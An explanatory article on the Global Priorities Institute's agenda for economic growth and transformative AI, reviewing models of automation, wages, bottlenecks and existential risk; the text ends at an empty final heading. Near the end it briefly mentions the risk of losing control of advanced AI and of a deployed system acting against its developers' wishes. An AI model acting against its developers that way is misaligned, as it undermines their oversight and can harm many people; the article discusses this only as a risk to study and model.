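# The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda on economic growth and transformative AI

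## What the agenda asked and how it framed AI

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford, where philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how people with limited resources can do the most good. It opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. In October 2020 it published version 2.1 of its research agenda, a long list of open questions for academics who might want to work with GPI. A few concern whether the world economy could move to a much higher growth rate, whether artificial intelligence (AI) could be the cause, and whether economic growth makes human extinction more or less likely. Economists have worked on these questions since, and some had started before the agenda came out.

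GPI called its field global priorities research. *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2020) defines the field by the single question of what to do with limited resources if the aim is to do the most good. The field drew on effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. Academics had not yet examined many of the movement's ideas. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill are philosophers, and the seven other research contributors include the economist Philip Trammell.

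The first part of the agenda is about longtermism. Greaves and colleagues define this as the view that the actions and policies open to us today differ in social value mainly because of their effects on the very long-term future. They start from the premises that all the effects of an action count, including the indirect ones, and that an effect has the same weight wherever and whenever it happens. Economists call equal weight over time a zero rate of pure time preference. At a rate of 2 per cent a year, a benefit five hundred years away counts for about a twenty-thousandth of the same benefit today, so the far future adds almost nothing to the total. At a zero rate the benefit counts in full, and because people could be around for a very long time, the far future may well dominate. Greaves and colleagues present longtermism as plausible and underexplored. They want a rigorous version of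 the argument for it and research on how far that argument depends on disputed assumptions.

The agenda has two parts, one on longtermism and one on general problems of setting priorities, each with eight themes. It has no separate economics section, and the questions within each theme appear under headings for philosophy, economics or both. Theme 1.6 covers growth, population and inequality. Greaves and colleagues warn that the entries, which are broad, still have to be turned into questions for actual papers.

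### The growth question

In Theme 1.6, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues write that GDP per head in Western countries has risen more than twentyfold in two hundred years. That requires growth of only about 1.5 per cent a year. Faster growth could therefore improve the entire course of the future, but they see several reasons why it might not. They list eight questions for economists and two for economists and philosophers together.

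One of the eight questions is whether the global economy is likely to move into a new growth mode, with a long-term growth rate significantly higher or lower than today's. The second part of the question is whether there are reasons to think that rapid improvements in AI will make the rate significantly higher. A growth mode is a long period in which the economy grows at a characteristic rate, as in the farming era or the industrial era. The idea appears in the title of a 2000 manuscript by the economist Robin Hanson, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*.

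Greaves and colleagues cite Hanson's manuscript and a 2020 paper by David Roodman for a faster growth mode, both of which use very long runs of historical data. They cite Robert Gordon's 2014 paper on the "demise" of US growth for a slower one. On AI, they cite Hanson's 2001 growth model with machine intelligence, William Nordhaus's 2015 search for signs of an approaching "economic singularity", a 2017 theoretical paper on AI and growth by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, and "Trammell 2020". The last is almost certainly *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a working paper by Trammell and Anton Korinek, because the theme's only other Trammell item from that year is an informal piece, and Greaves and colleagues label informal pieces as such.

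So from the start, the evidence was of different kinds that could not simply be combined. A model shows what would follow if machines could do certain tasks. Historical data show how growth has changed before, but not that AI will change it again. Greaves and colleagues were aware of this problem. In theme 1.8, on forecasting, they ask whether the long-run implications of economic theories, including growth models, should count as empirical predictions.

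Besides the question about growth modes, the theme includes the question of what happens to growth if the population declines. Models in which growth comes from new ideas usually assume a constant or growing population. AI is thus one of several influences on the long-run growth rate, and some of the others would lower it.

Even a definite yes on whether AI will speed up growth would not settle much for a longtermist. The value of faster growth depends on the first question in the theme, which is how well GDP per head tracks human welfare and whether the gains from growth have a ceiling. Output per head might have an upper limit, or extra consumption might at some point stop making people better off. If people reach the ceiling at a hundred times today's income, growth of 2 per cent a year gets them there in about 230 years, and growth of 20 per cent in about 25. Arriving two centuries earlier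 matters enormously to the people who live in those centuries but makes almost no difference over a future of a million years, whereas extinction loses everything that would have come after it. If there is no ceiling, or a very distant one, the growth rate matters far more.

### Growth and extinction

The questions about extinction belong to theme 1.3, on catastrophic risk, and two of them involve growth. Greaves and colleagues ask how economists can adapt endogenous growth models to weigh the long-term benefits of growth against the catastrophic risks that may come with new technology. (In an endogenous growth model, technical progress depends on choices people make, such as how much research to do.) They also ask how the risk of human extinction will change over time, and whether it will fall as growth leads people to invest more in safety. In both places they cite *Life and Growth*, a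 2016 article by Charles Jones, and *Existential Risk and Growth*, a 2020 working paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner.

Greaves and colleagues point out that cutting near-term extinction risk is worth most if the risk is high now and very low afterwards. They give no figures, but a simple example shows why. Suppose the chance of extinction is one in ten this century and in every century after it. Humanity can then expect to survive nine more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk would raise that to ten. If the danger instead ends with this century and humanity then lasts another million years, removing the same risk gains about a thousand centuries in expectation. A model in which growth lowers the risk would therefore strengthen the case for safety work today, and it might also strengthen the case for growth.

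In theme 1.5 of the agenda, on governance, Greaves and colleagues note that "inclusive" governments seem to go with faster growth and a lower chance of wars. If so, good institutions could cause both growth and safety, and a correlation between the two would reveal little about how growth itself affects safety.

Neither of the growth questions in theme 1.3 mentions AI. The danger there is technological development in general. The AI question in theme 1.6 does not mention risk. AI and risk appear together only in the growth theme's list of informal reading, in the title of a 2013 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (FAI is "friendly AI", an advanced AI whose goals are good for people.) This is a rather large gap, because an AI able to change the growth rate of the world economy might also be dangerous.

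### AI as a cause of faster growth

AI plays a small part in the 2020 agenda. Apart from the growth question and its subject label, it appears only in the titles of cited works and once in an appendix on animal welfare, where Greaves and colleagues ask what sorts of entities can be sentient and list some forms of AI as candidates. The phrase "transformative AI" occurs only in the title of Trammell and Korinek's paper. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is in a reading list, but no question about superintelligence accompanies it.

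Three years earlier, AI had been more prominent and had played a different role. In *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (2017), Greaves and MacAskill reported that effective altruists who wanted to prevent human extinction concentrated on new pathogens and AI. It is not clear why the emphasis changed, but the reason may have been a division of labour. One commenter on the Institute's forum post *Introducing GPI's new research agenda* (2019) noticed that the agenda had nothing on which risks to the future are the most worrying, and guessed that others, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, were covering that.

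The 2020 agenda retained only the framing of AI as a possible cause of a change in the growth rate. On this approach, the machines' abilities do not matter in themselves. If a system beat people at any number of tests but growth did not change, the answer to the question in theme 1.6 would still be no. The growth rate matters in turn because of its effect on long-run welfare, taking the ceiling into account. The approach has an understandable appeal for economists, because national statistical offices measure growth, whereas there is no agreed measure of "human-level" intelligence. But it leaves out the possibility that AI could move income from workers to the owners of machines without changing growth.

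Trammell and Korinek's definition covers that case. Industrial economies have long had a fairly steady growth rate of output per head and a fairly stable labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. Under their definition, AI is transformative if it breaks one or both of these regularities. In the later *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Ajay Agrawal (2025) instead require a sustained rise in productivity growth to several times its historical average.

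Two economists who give different odds on transformative AI may be talking about different events. An AI that left growth at 2 per cent a year but cut the labour share from 60 per cent to 20 would be transformative by Trammell and Korinek's definition but not by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's, and it would give Greaves and colleagues no reason to expect a new growth mode. An AI that permanently raised growth from 2 per cent to 3 would arguably break the old regularity and so pass Trammell and Korinek's test. It would fall well short of Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's productivity threshold, and it is debatable whether that growth would be "significantly higher" in the 2020 agenda's sense.

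### Which came first

The two main GPI papers on growth and AI, Trammell and Korinek's and Aschenbrenner's, already appear in the October 2020 agenda as working papers, so they cannot simply have been written in response to it. Trammell also worked on both the agenda and one of the papers. Some of the influence very likely ran from the research to the agenda's questions.

The previous version, from February 2019, supports the same reading. It had four authors, including Trammell. In *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2019) called theme 1.6 "Economic indices for longtermists". By October 2020 the theme was about growth, though two of its questions, about which economic indices best stand in for long-term welfare, seem to be left over from the old theme. In the 2019 introduction to longtermism, Greaves and colleagues also wrote that mainstream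 economists and policy researchers generally believe the best way to affect the future is to promote development or growth. That remark is missing from the 2020 version, which has a separate theme on the benefits, costs and limits of growth.

In a December 2019 update on its activities, the Global Priorities Institute wrote that it hoped to make much more progress on the economics side soon. Growth was the sixth of the agenda's eight themes, but its position is only a rough guide to its priority. When a reader asked in 2019 whether the order of the themes reflected priorities, the Institute answered that it did so loosely, as far as keeping similar subjects together allowed.

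### The 2024 agenda and the end of GPI

By November 2024 the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) had separate agendas for philosophy, economics and psychology. Its *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) has no section on longtermism and covers AI under its own heading, 2.2. Section 2.4 contains the old question about growth modes, now phrased as how likely the economy is to move to a new growth *regime* with a much higher or lower rate. The references still include Gordon, Roodman, Nordhaus and Aghion, but no longer Hanson.

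Under the AI heading, the Global Priorities Institute also asks how likely it is that bottlenecks could prevent explosive growth. Some economists have suggested that AI may lead to explosive growth, which in this debate usually means that world output grows by more than 30 per cent a year, enough to double in under three years. Others expect bottlenecks, which are essential tasks that are hard to replace and slow to improve, so they hold back total output however productive everything else becomes. For example, even if software can draw up the plans for a house in a second, the house still takes a year if the builders need that long. On this question, the agenda again cites Aghion and co-authors, as well as a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu.

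This is a better question than the one from 2020. Almost anyone could grant that there are reasons to expect faster growth from AI, because a reason can be weak. To say how likely bottlenecks are to prevent explosive growth, an economist has to identify the tasks that would hold growth back and estimate by how much. The agenda also moved Trammell and Korinek's paper to a question about AI's effects on political institutions and inequality, which suits the half of their definition that concerns the labour share.

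The risk questions became broader. In section 2.1, the Global Priorities Institute asks how the yearly risk of global and existential catastrophes will change, given the suggestion that people value extra consumption less and their lives more as they grow richer. In section 2.4, it asks how growth, population and inequality affect global catastrophic risks. These include threats that could kill a tenth of the world's population, so results about extinction may not apply to them. AI still has a separate heading from growth and catastrophe, though one question under it is how governments should regulate a risky technology when they may learn about it only by letting people use it.

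Eva Vivalt, an economist, directed GPI while it prepared the 2024 agendas. After they came out, as she was leaving GPI for personal reasons, she wrote that most global priorities research was being done at other institutions, which she took as a sign that the field had matured. In economics and psychology, she wrote, GPI had only "stubs", and most of the work it supported, more with ideas and meetings than with money, was done elsewhere.

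On growth and AI, the final list of publications supports her claim. In it, the Global Priorities Institute marks Trammell and Charles Jones as affiliates, and Korinek and Aschenbrenner as neither staff nor affiliates. The short history above the list gives no reason for the institute's closure in July 2025. It links to an older version of the agenda for readers who want a broader set of economics topics than the 2024 version has.

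## What growth models say about automation

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economic theory, is the GPI paper on growth closest to the agenda's question about a new growth mode. It puts models by many economists into one notation and works out what automation would do in each to growth, wages and the labour share. GPI issued the first version as Working Paper 8-2020, subtitled "a guide to the vast range of possibilities". The National Bureau of Economic Research, a US network of economists, published a new version in October 2023 and a heavy revision in September 2025. The article appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026.

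Trammell and Korinek's conclusions became firmer between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, they wrote that AI in production "typically" speeds up growth and lowers the labour share, and that AI in research speeds up growth further. In the 2025 revision, they argue that full automation of production would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, while automated research might not do so by itself. Their conclusions are firmer partly because the revision is mainly about machines that can do essentially all work, whereas the earlier version gave more space to partial automation, where results vary a lot. They do not estimate how likely any of these developments are in either version.

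### Automated production

A production function is a formula for how much output an economy gets from its inputs, usually capital K (machines, buildings, software) and labour L. A common form is

Y = [(aK)^ρ + (bL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where a and b measure how productive capital and labour are, and ρ, which is at most 1, sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution instead, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). It is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes 1 per cent dearer relative to capital.

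The models' predictions depend most on whether σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is above or below one. If σ is below one, adding machines without adding workers can raise output only up to a limit, because a thousand lorries are of little use to ten drivers. More machines can sustain growth without more workers if σ is above one. Most estimates for today's economies are below one, so long-run growth depends on technology that makes workers more productive. In rich countries, this growth has been about 2 per cent a year.

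If machines can do every task in production as perfect substitutes for workers, then ρ = 1 and output is aK + bL. As machines accumulate, the workers' share of output becomes negligible. If people invest a share s of output each year and a share d of the capital stock wears out, the economy grows at about sa − d. With invented values of s = 25 per cent, d = 5 per cent and a = 1 (a machine produces output worth as much as the machine itself each year), growth is 20 per cent a year without any technical progress.

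The result is sensitive to *a*. With *a* = 0.4, growth is only 5 per cent. Trammell and Korinek make a non-trivial exception for machines that copy themselves slowly. But if *a* improves steadily, the growth rate keeps rising. If *a* grows by 2 per cent a year, it goes from 0.4 to 1 in about 46 years.

Natural resources could slow this down. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which land, their name for all fixed resources, always receives 5 per cent of income. Growth then settles at the rate of technical progress divided by land's share. With 1 per cent technical progress, that is 20 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent when capital receives a third of income, roughly as it does now. If nothing can substitute for the scarce resource, growth eventually stops. Trammell and Korinek think such a limit is far off, since people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight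 delivers to the Earth's surface.

Full automation can arrive even if robots never become cheaper. If a robot that can do any job costs a fixed amount and wages keep rising, at some point building the robot becomes profitable. Trammell and Korinek infer that rapid growth with a falling labour share will probably come eventually, whatever current data show. This inference depends on such a robot being possible at some finite cost.

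### Automated research

Suppose instead that machines do all the research but production still needs workers. The usual research equation goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. With machines in place of human researchers it becomes

dA/dt = A^φ × K^λ

where A is the level of technology. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder.

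Because production needs workers, output is roughly technology (A) times labor (L). Capital (K) keeps pace with output, so A × L can replace K in the equation, and the rate at which A increases is then proportional to A^(φ+λ). Better technology raises output, which pays for more research machines, which improve technology further. With a constant population, growth accelerates without limit only if φ + λ > 1. If the sum is below 1, each round of this loop is weaker than the last, and long-run growth still depends on population growth.

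With φ = −2.1 and λ = 1, λ + φ is −1.1, far too low for a growth explosion. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, technology grows by about 0.32 per cent a year when people do the research and by 0.48 per cent when machines do. These values of φ and λ are close to published ones. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that λ/(1 − φ) is about one third for the US economy as a whole, which gives φ = −2 if λ is 1. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argued in 2024 that the average ability of researchers has fallen as the profession has grown, which would not happen with copies of one good AI system. Correcting for this decline raises the ratio to about three fifths. Automating research would then raise technology growth from 0.6 to 1.5 per cent a year, still without an explosion.

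For computer chips, by contrast, the ratio is about 5, assuming ideas from other industries did not help, because chip efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the workforce that improves it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's estimates for AI software are also above one. The effect of automating research therefore depends heavily on whether automated research would behave like research in general or like research on chips and software.

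*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies the same equation to AI software. Even in the favourable case, software quality in its example has to double about 8.5 times before its growth rate is ten times higher. The type of improvement matters too. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), gains in efficiency have the same role as population growth, because they let the same chips run more AI researchers. If AI systems only become more capable, the number of researchers is fixed and progress slows.

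Growth could also surge temporarily before settling at a long-run rate of 0.48 per cent. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with software as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers today. The number of chips has been growing fast. A surge that is temporary in the model could still have permanent effects if the virtual researchers worked out how to automate production.

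### Both together

When machines take over in both production and research, they build more machines and also improve them. Let α be capital's exponent in production, which equals its share of income, and let ξ be its exponent in research. Growth then accelerates without limit if

ξ/(1 − α) > 1 − φ.

With φ = −2.1, the right-hand side is 3.1. If machines do all research, so that ξ = 1, but α is still about a third, the left-hand side is only 1.5. It exceeds 3.1 once α is above roughly 0.68. If land receives 5 per cent of income and machines do everything else, the left-hand side is 20. If machines do everything and land is no constraint, α is 1 and the condition holds however hard ideas are to find. This is why Trammell and Korinek can be much more confident about full automation than about automating research alone.

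Output in this model becomes infinite at a finite date, which economists call a singularity. This is impossible in a real economy, and Trammell and Korinek expect that scarce resources or a limited stock of possible discoveries would eventually slow growth, but only after a substantial period of acceleration.

Partial automation may be enough for explosive growth if it happens in the right places. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors that help one another, with higher output funding more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Korinek is a co-author, so the paper partly continues the review.

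### Wages and the labour share

Wages can rise even while the labour share falls. If output per worker rises tenfold, wages double when the labour share drops from 60 to 12 per cent, but halve when it drops to 3 per cent. In nearly all the cases with automated production that Trammell and Korinek review, the labour share falls towards zero. The main exception is an economy where machines can copy themselves but people are still needed to make consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek reach no general conclusion about wages.

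Wages rise quickly if machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have exactly the same skills as locals, local wages return to their original level once investors have supplied equipment for the extra workers. If their skills differ, locals gain as a group, although those who compete directly with the immigrants may lose.

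But better robots can also draw capital away from workers. In a model where one part of the economy uses only robots and another uses people with equipment, investors put their money into robots as robots improve, which leaves each worker with less equipment. If equipment earns a third of the income in the part that employs people, wages rise only if workers' productivity grows more than half as fast as that of robots. Fixed resources make things worse for workers. If the model includes land, machines substitute perfectly for workers, and only machines improve, wages fall towards zero even as output soars.

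Wages can also rise before they fall, as Korinek and Donghyun Suh found in a 2024 model in which machines gradually take over all tasks. Early wage growth would therefore not be much reassurance. Some demand for human workers may survive simply because customers want a person, for instance in childcare, sport or religious services, but theory does not determine how much those customers would pay.

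AI can lower wages in some jobs while raising them in others. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, and wages in all other jobs are 34 per cent higher.

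### The bottleneck argument

The most dramatic results above assume that machines can do everything. They may be able to do only most things for quite some time, and Aghion, Jones and Jones showed that this limit could make an enormous difference.

In one growth model, output requires many different tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below one. Each year machines take over a constant fraction θ of the tasks that people still do. The same number of workers then concentrates on fewer tasks, and output grows at a rate that approaches θ/(1 − σ). With θ = 1 per cent and σ = 0.5, that is 2 per cent a year, even as the human tasks shrink to almost none. Workers keep a large share of income because their remaining tasks are scarce and everything else depends on them. Charles Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, points out that 150 years of automation,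 including electricity and computers, have not sped up growth. AI might be just the latest invention that keeps growth at 2 per cent.

The argument is at its strongest in a later paper. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share x of GDP, output rises by a factor of

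[1/(1 − x)]^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2 per cent of US GDP, so if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, making software infinitely productive would raise output by about 2 per cent, once. Jones and Tonetti think σ is nearer 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in a third of the economy, equivalent to about half of all paid work, would raise output by less than a fifth. Part of their evidence is that the share of income going to computers has fallen since 2000 even though computing power has grown enormously, as one would expect if cheap computing cannot replace the other things an economy needs.

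In their simulations, machines improve and take over more tasks in both production and research. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth is near 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks must still be done by people. These numbers are preliminary and date from March 2026. Bayesian Investor's blog reply, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), reports that by July the fastest scenario had growth of 13 per cent by 2040.

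I would not lean hard on the historical half of the calibration.

Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines took over and when, a step they call heroic. Those estimates imply that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation actually happened half as fast, that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points.

Economists who expect explosive growth mostly accept the bottleneck argument but dispute how long bottlenecks would last. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu gave about a 50 per cent chance that growth would rise at least tenfold, if AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks arrives this century. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent the singularity in their model if machines take over tasks fast enough. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume,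 and therefore expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

The two sides are closer than they look from their headline numbers. Even if AI only continues past patterns, growth in Jones and Tonetti's central case eventually climbs to 19 per cent a year, though this takes a very long time. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) also describes weak links as delaying the large gains.

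A burst of very fast growth lasting a few years would not be a new growth mode in the agenda's sense either. With σ = 0.5, infinite productivity in a third of the economy raises output by half. Spread over three years, that adds about 14 percentage points to annual growth, which then falls back. Growth also reaches 15 per cent in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, although their model leaves out the feedback that could produce a singularity.

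### One family of models

On *Epoch After Hours*, a podcast from the research non-profit Epoch AI, Trammell said that economists who study AI and explosive growth rely too much on Jones's research equation, in which only a lack of research effort holds technology back. This criticism applies to much of his own work. In the rival "Schumpeterian" models, firms pay for an invention only if they can profit from it before a better one comes along. If inventions arrive too quickly, nobody has a reason to fund them. Many of these models already treat research as something capital does, so automating it changes nothing. Trammell considers that too extreme and thinks Jones's account is closer to the truth, but he would like to see more work on the alternatives.

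Trammell also doubts that research can go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work on it. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of a robot factory. However many engineers join the team, they cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others. The outcome depends on how fast people and machines get better at dividing up research and combining the results. If this ability keeps pace with the number of AI researchers, the standard results still hold. If it improves somewhat more slowly, the explosion comes later, and if it improves much more slowly, growth may rise without accelerating indefinitely. Trammell still thinks an explosion is likely, but hardly anyone has tried to measure how fast this ability improves.

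A different weakness of task models is that they can miss how doing one task helps a person do another. Trammell learned about this from Pamela Mishkin, a researcher at OpenAI. An AI might write an email better than she could, but if she has to discuss it on a call afterwards, it may be quicker to write it herself, because she would then remember what it says. The AI makes no difference until it can handle the call as well. In that case, the gains from automation would come later and more suddenly than a task model predicts.

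Trammell now regards economic theory as "primarily a destructive project", most useful for showing that an outcome that seemed inevitable is not. For example, growth need not explode when research is automated, and workers need not become poorer if the labour share collapses. But the models cannot establish whether or when machines will do the last few tasks, and it may be impossible to tell from the growth rate for a long time. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulations, an economy that eventually automates everything and one in which people always do 3 per cent of tasks look the same for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes in the first and falls towards 0.5 per cent a year in the second.

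## What models say about growth and existential risk

The models of automation leave out the possibility that new technology kills everyone. Leopold Aschenbrenner built a growth model around that possibility in 2019, during a summer fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with Trammell as his mentor. In his draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, risk rises with total consumption and falls with total effort on safety. With moderate parameter values, risk first rises and then falls as people get richer, so faster growth is more dangerous at first but improves the odds of survival in the long run. If risk increases steeply with the size of the economy and research soon runs into diminishing returns, catastrophe may be unavoidable.

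*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives two separate reasons why faster progress might make humanity safer. GPI issued an earlier version as Working Paper 6-2020. Trammell then joined as co-author, and the two replaced the model with a simpler one.

### Less time in danger

The hazard rate, δ, is the chance per year that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Trammell and Aschenbrenner first assume that it depends only on the level of technology, A. The chance that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is then

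S = e^(−∫δ(A)dt)

where the integral adds up the hazard over all future years. Suppose the world has to pass through a range of technologies at which the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year. If that takes 200 years, the chance of getting through is e^(−0.2), or 81.9 per cent. If it takes 100 years, the chance is 90.5 per cent. Each technology is as dangerous as before, but people spend half as long with it.

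Even if the next technologies are more dangerous than today's, faster progress lowers the total risk. It raises the risk over the next few decades, but people would have reached those technologies anyway. Stopping technological progress for good is the worst option. If technology stays at a level where the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving ten thousand is less than one in 20,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

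The result depends on two conditions. First, the hazard must fall towards zero fast enough for its total over time to be finite. Otherwise catastrophe is certain, and a temporary burst of faster progress cannot prevent it, although permanently faster progress sometimes can. Second, everything that affects the risk must speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve with time, regardless of how fast technology advances. In that case, speeding up technology alone can reduce a decent chance of survival to zero.

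### Why the hazard might fall

The second reason is that richer people will pay more for safety. In the 2024 model, consumption and the hazard rate are

C = A·x  and  δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β

where x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy and δ̄ is a constant. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning risky kinds of production. The exponent α is how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β is how strongly sacrifice lowers it. A government that may care little about the distant future chooses x.

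While people are poor, extra consumption matters a lot to them, so they sacrifice none of it for safety and the hazard rises with technology. As they grow richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and their future is worth more, so they give up more consumption for safety and the hazard starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the inverted U that some economists have found between income and pollution. The prospect of faster growth later also makes people more careful now, because they have more to lose.

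How far the hazard falls depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption declines. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing if γ is 1, and half as much as the previous doubling if γ is 2. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. At exactly 1, the hazard falls towards zero, but so slowly that the total hazard over time still grows without limit.

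In an illustrative simulation with γ = 1.5 and 2 per cent growth, the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent. A sudden leap of ten years' worth of progress would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

The curve also depends on β being larger than α. This means that people with better technology can always become safer by keeping their old level of consumption and spending all the gains on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume this because otherwise only an end to consumption could prevent catastrophe, but that reason does not show that the assumption holds for any particular technology.

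The philosopher David Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that today's danger is temporary, according to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*. He objects to the 2020 version on the grounds that growth in technology, rather than consumption, probably drives the most worrying risks. In the 2024 equation, technology raises the hazard directly, which partly addresses his objection. The change does less to address Carl Shulman's argument, quoted in a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that fear of conquest can lead countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are.

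Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a sufficiently severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their conclusion. They also stress that they are not arguing against regulation. In their model, growth makes people safer partly because it leads to strict regulation sooner.

### Danger from the advance itself

Acceleration can also raise risk if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from living with it. Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, a technology that destroys civilisation. Drawing faster brings out any black ball sooner but does not change whether the urn contains one.

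Trammell and Aschenbrenner model such "transition risk" by multiplying the hazard by the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Suppose progress doubles in speed and safety policy stays the same. If ζ is 1, the yearly hazard doubles, but the world passes through each range of technology in half the time, so the total risk is unchanged. If ζ is 2, the yearly hazard quadruples and the total risk doubles. If ζ is below 1, faster progress still lowers the total risk.

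Once people are making sacrifices for safety, this threshold rises from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. In the simulation, however, people make no sacrifices for about another 25 years, and the threshold stays at 1 until then. The higher figure also assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once, as testing wastewater for new diseases does, unlike protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself.

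In the December 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate can be finite because faster growth increases transition risk if risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

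An invented example shows how the two kinds of risk trade off. Suppose existing technology poses a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, and developing new technology adds 0.025 per cent a year at today's speed, an amount that rises with the square of the speed. Over a stretch of progress that would take 100 years at today's speed, the yearly hazards add up to 12.5 per cent at that speed, 10 per cent at double, 12.5 per cent at four times and 21 per cent at eight times. If technology now improves by 2 per cent a year, a rate of 30 per cent would be fifteen times today's speed. 2PM concludes that people should speed up progress to reduce risk rather than wait for the risk to pass, but in this example speeding up reduces total risk only until progress reaches double today's speed.

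### Whether AI is an exception

Losing control of an advanced AI looks like a transition risk, because the danger comes from building a system whose behaviour nobody yet knows. Commenters on the 2019 draft made this point. One of them, riceissa, cited Wei Dai's argument that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, so slower growth leaves more time for safety work. Yudkowsky argues that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among a large team than work on safe AI. If either is right, a general acceleration speeds up safety less than danger, and the second condition above fails.

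One person replying in the comments on Aschenbrenner's draft conceded that the hazard depends partly on "experiments that might go wrong", but guessed that such experiments account for little of today's risk. If the current hazard is 1 per cent a century, halting growth might lower it only to 0.8 per cent, because existing nuclear weapons and climate instability would remain. However, the same person said that most of the risk Toby Ord estimates for this century comes from technologies that don't exist yet.

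AI also adds to the risk people face even when technology stops advancing. Criminals can misuse a released model for as long as they have it, and a deployed system gets more chances to act against its developers' wishes the longer it runs. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes both kinds of danger in a model of an AI company. In the model, slowing down does not by itself reduce the danger of each advance, and it prolongs exposure to existing systems, so it makes people safer only if the company uses the extra time for safety research that works.

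In Gan's example, based on the judgements of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, there is a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe during 18 months of full-speed development. If the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and starts development late, the risk falls to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. The risk falls because computing power quadruples every year, so a company that starts a year late can follow the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. These figures depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

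A small reduction in the risk from AI would be enough to justify delay. If all other dangers together pose an existential risk of 0.1 per cent a year, waiting ten years lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point. If ten more years of safety research cut the risk from AI from 10 per cent to 8 per cent, waiting would be safer. The case for speed therefore probably does not apply to the risk of losing control of AI.

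This does not contradict Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result, which is about speeding up all technology equally. They say that holding back particular technologies may well reduce risk. But slowing one technology is harder to distinguish from slowing all of them if AI becomes the main source of growth, because slowing AI would then slow almost everything else too.

### Whether to take the gamble

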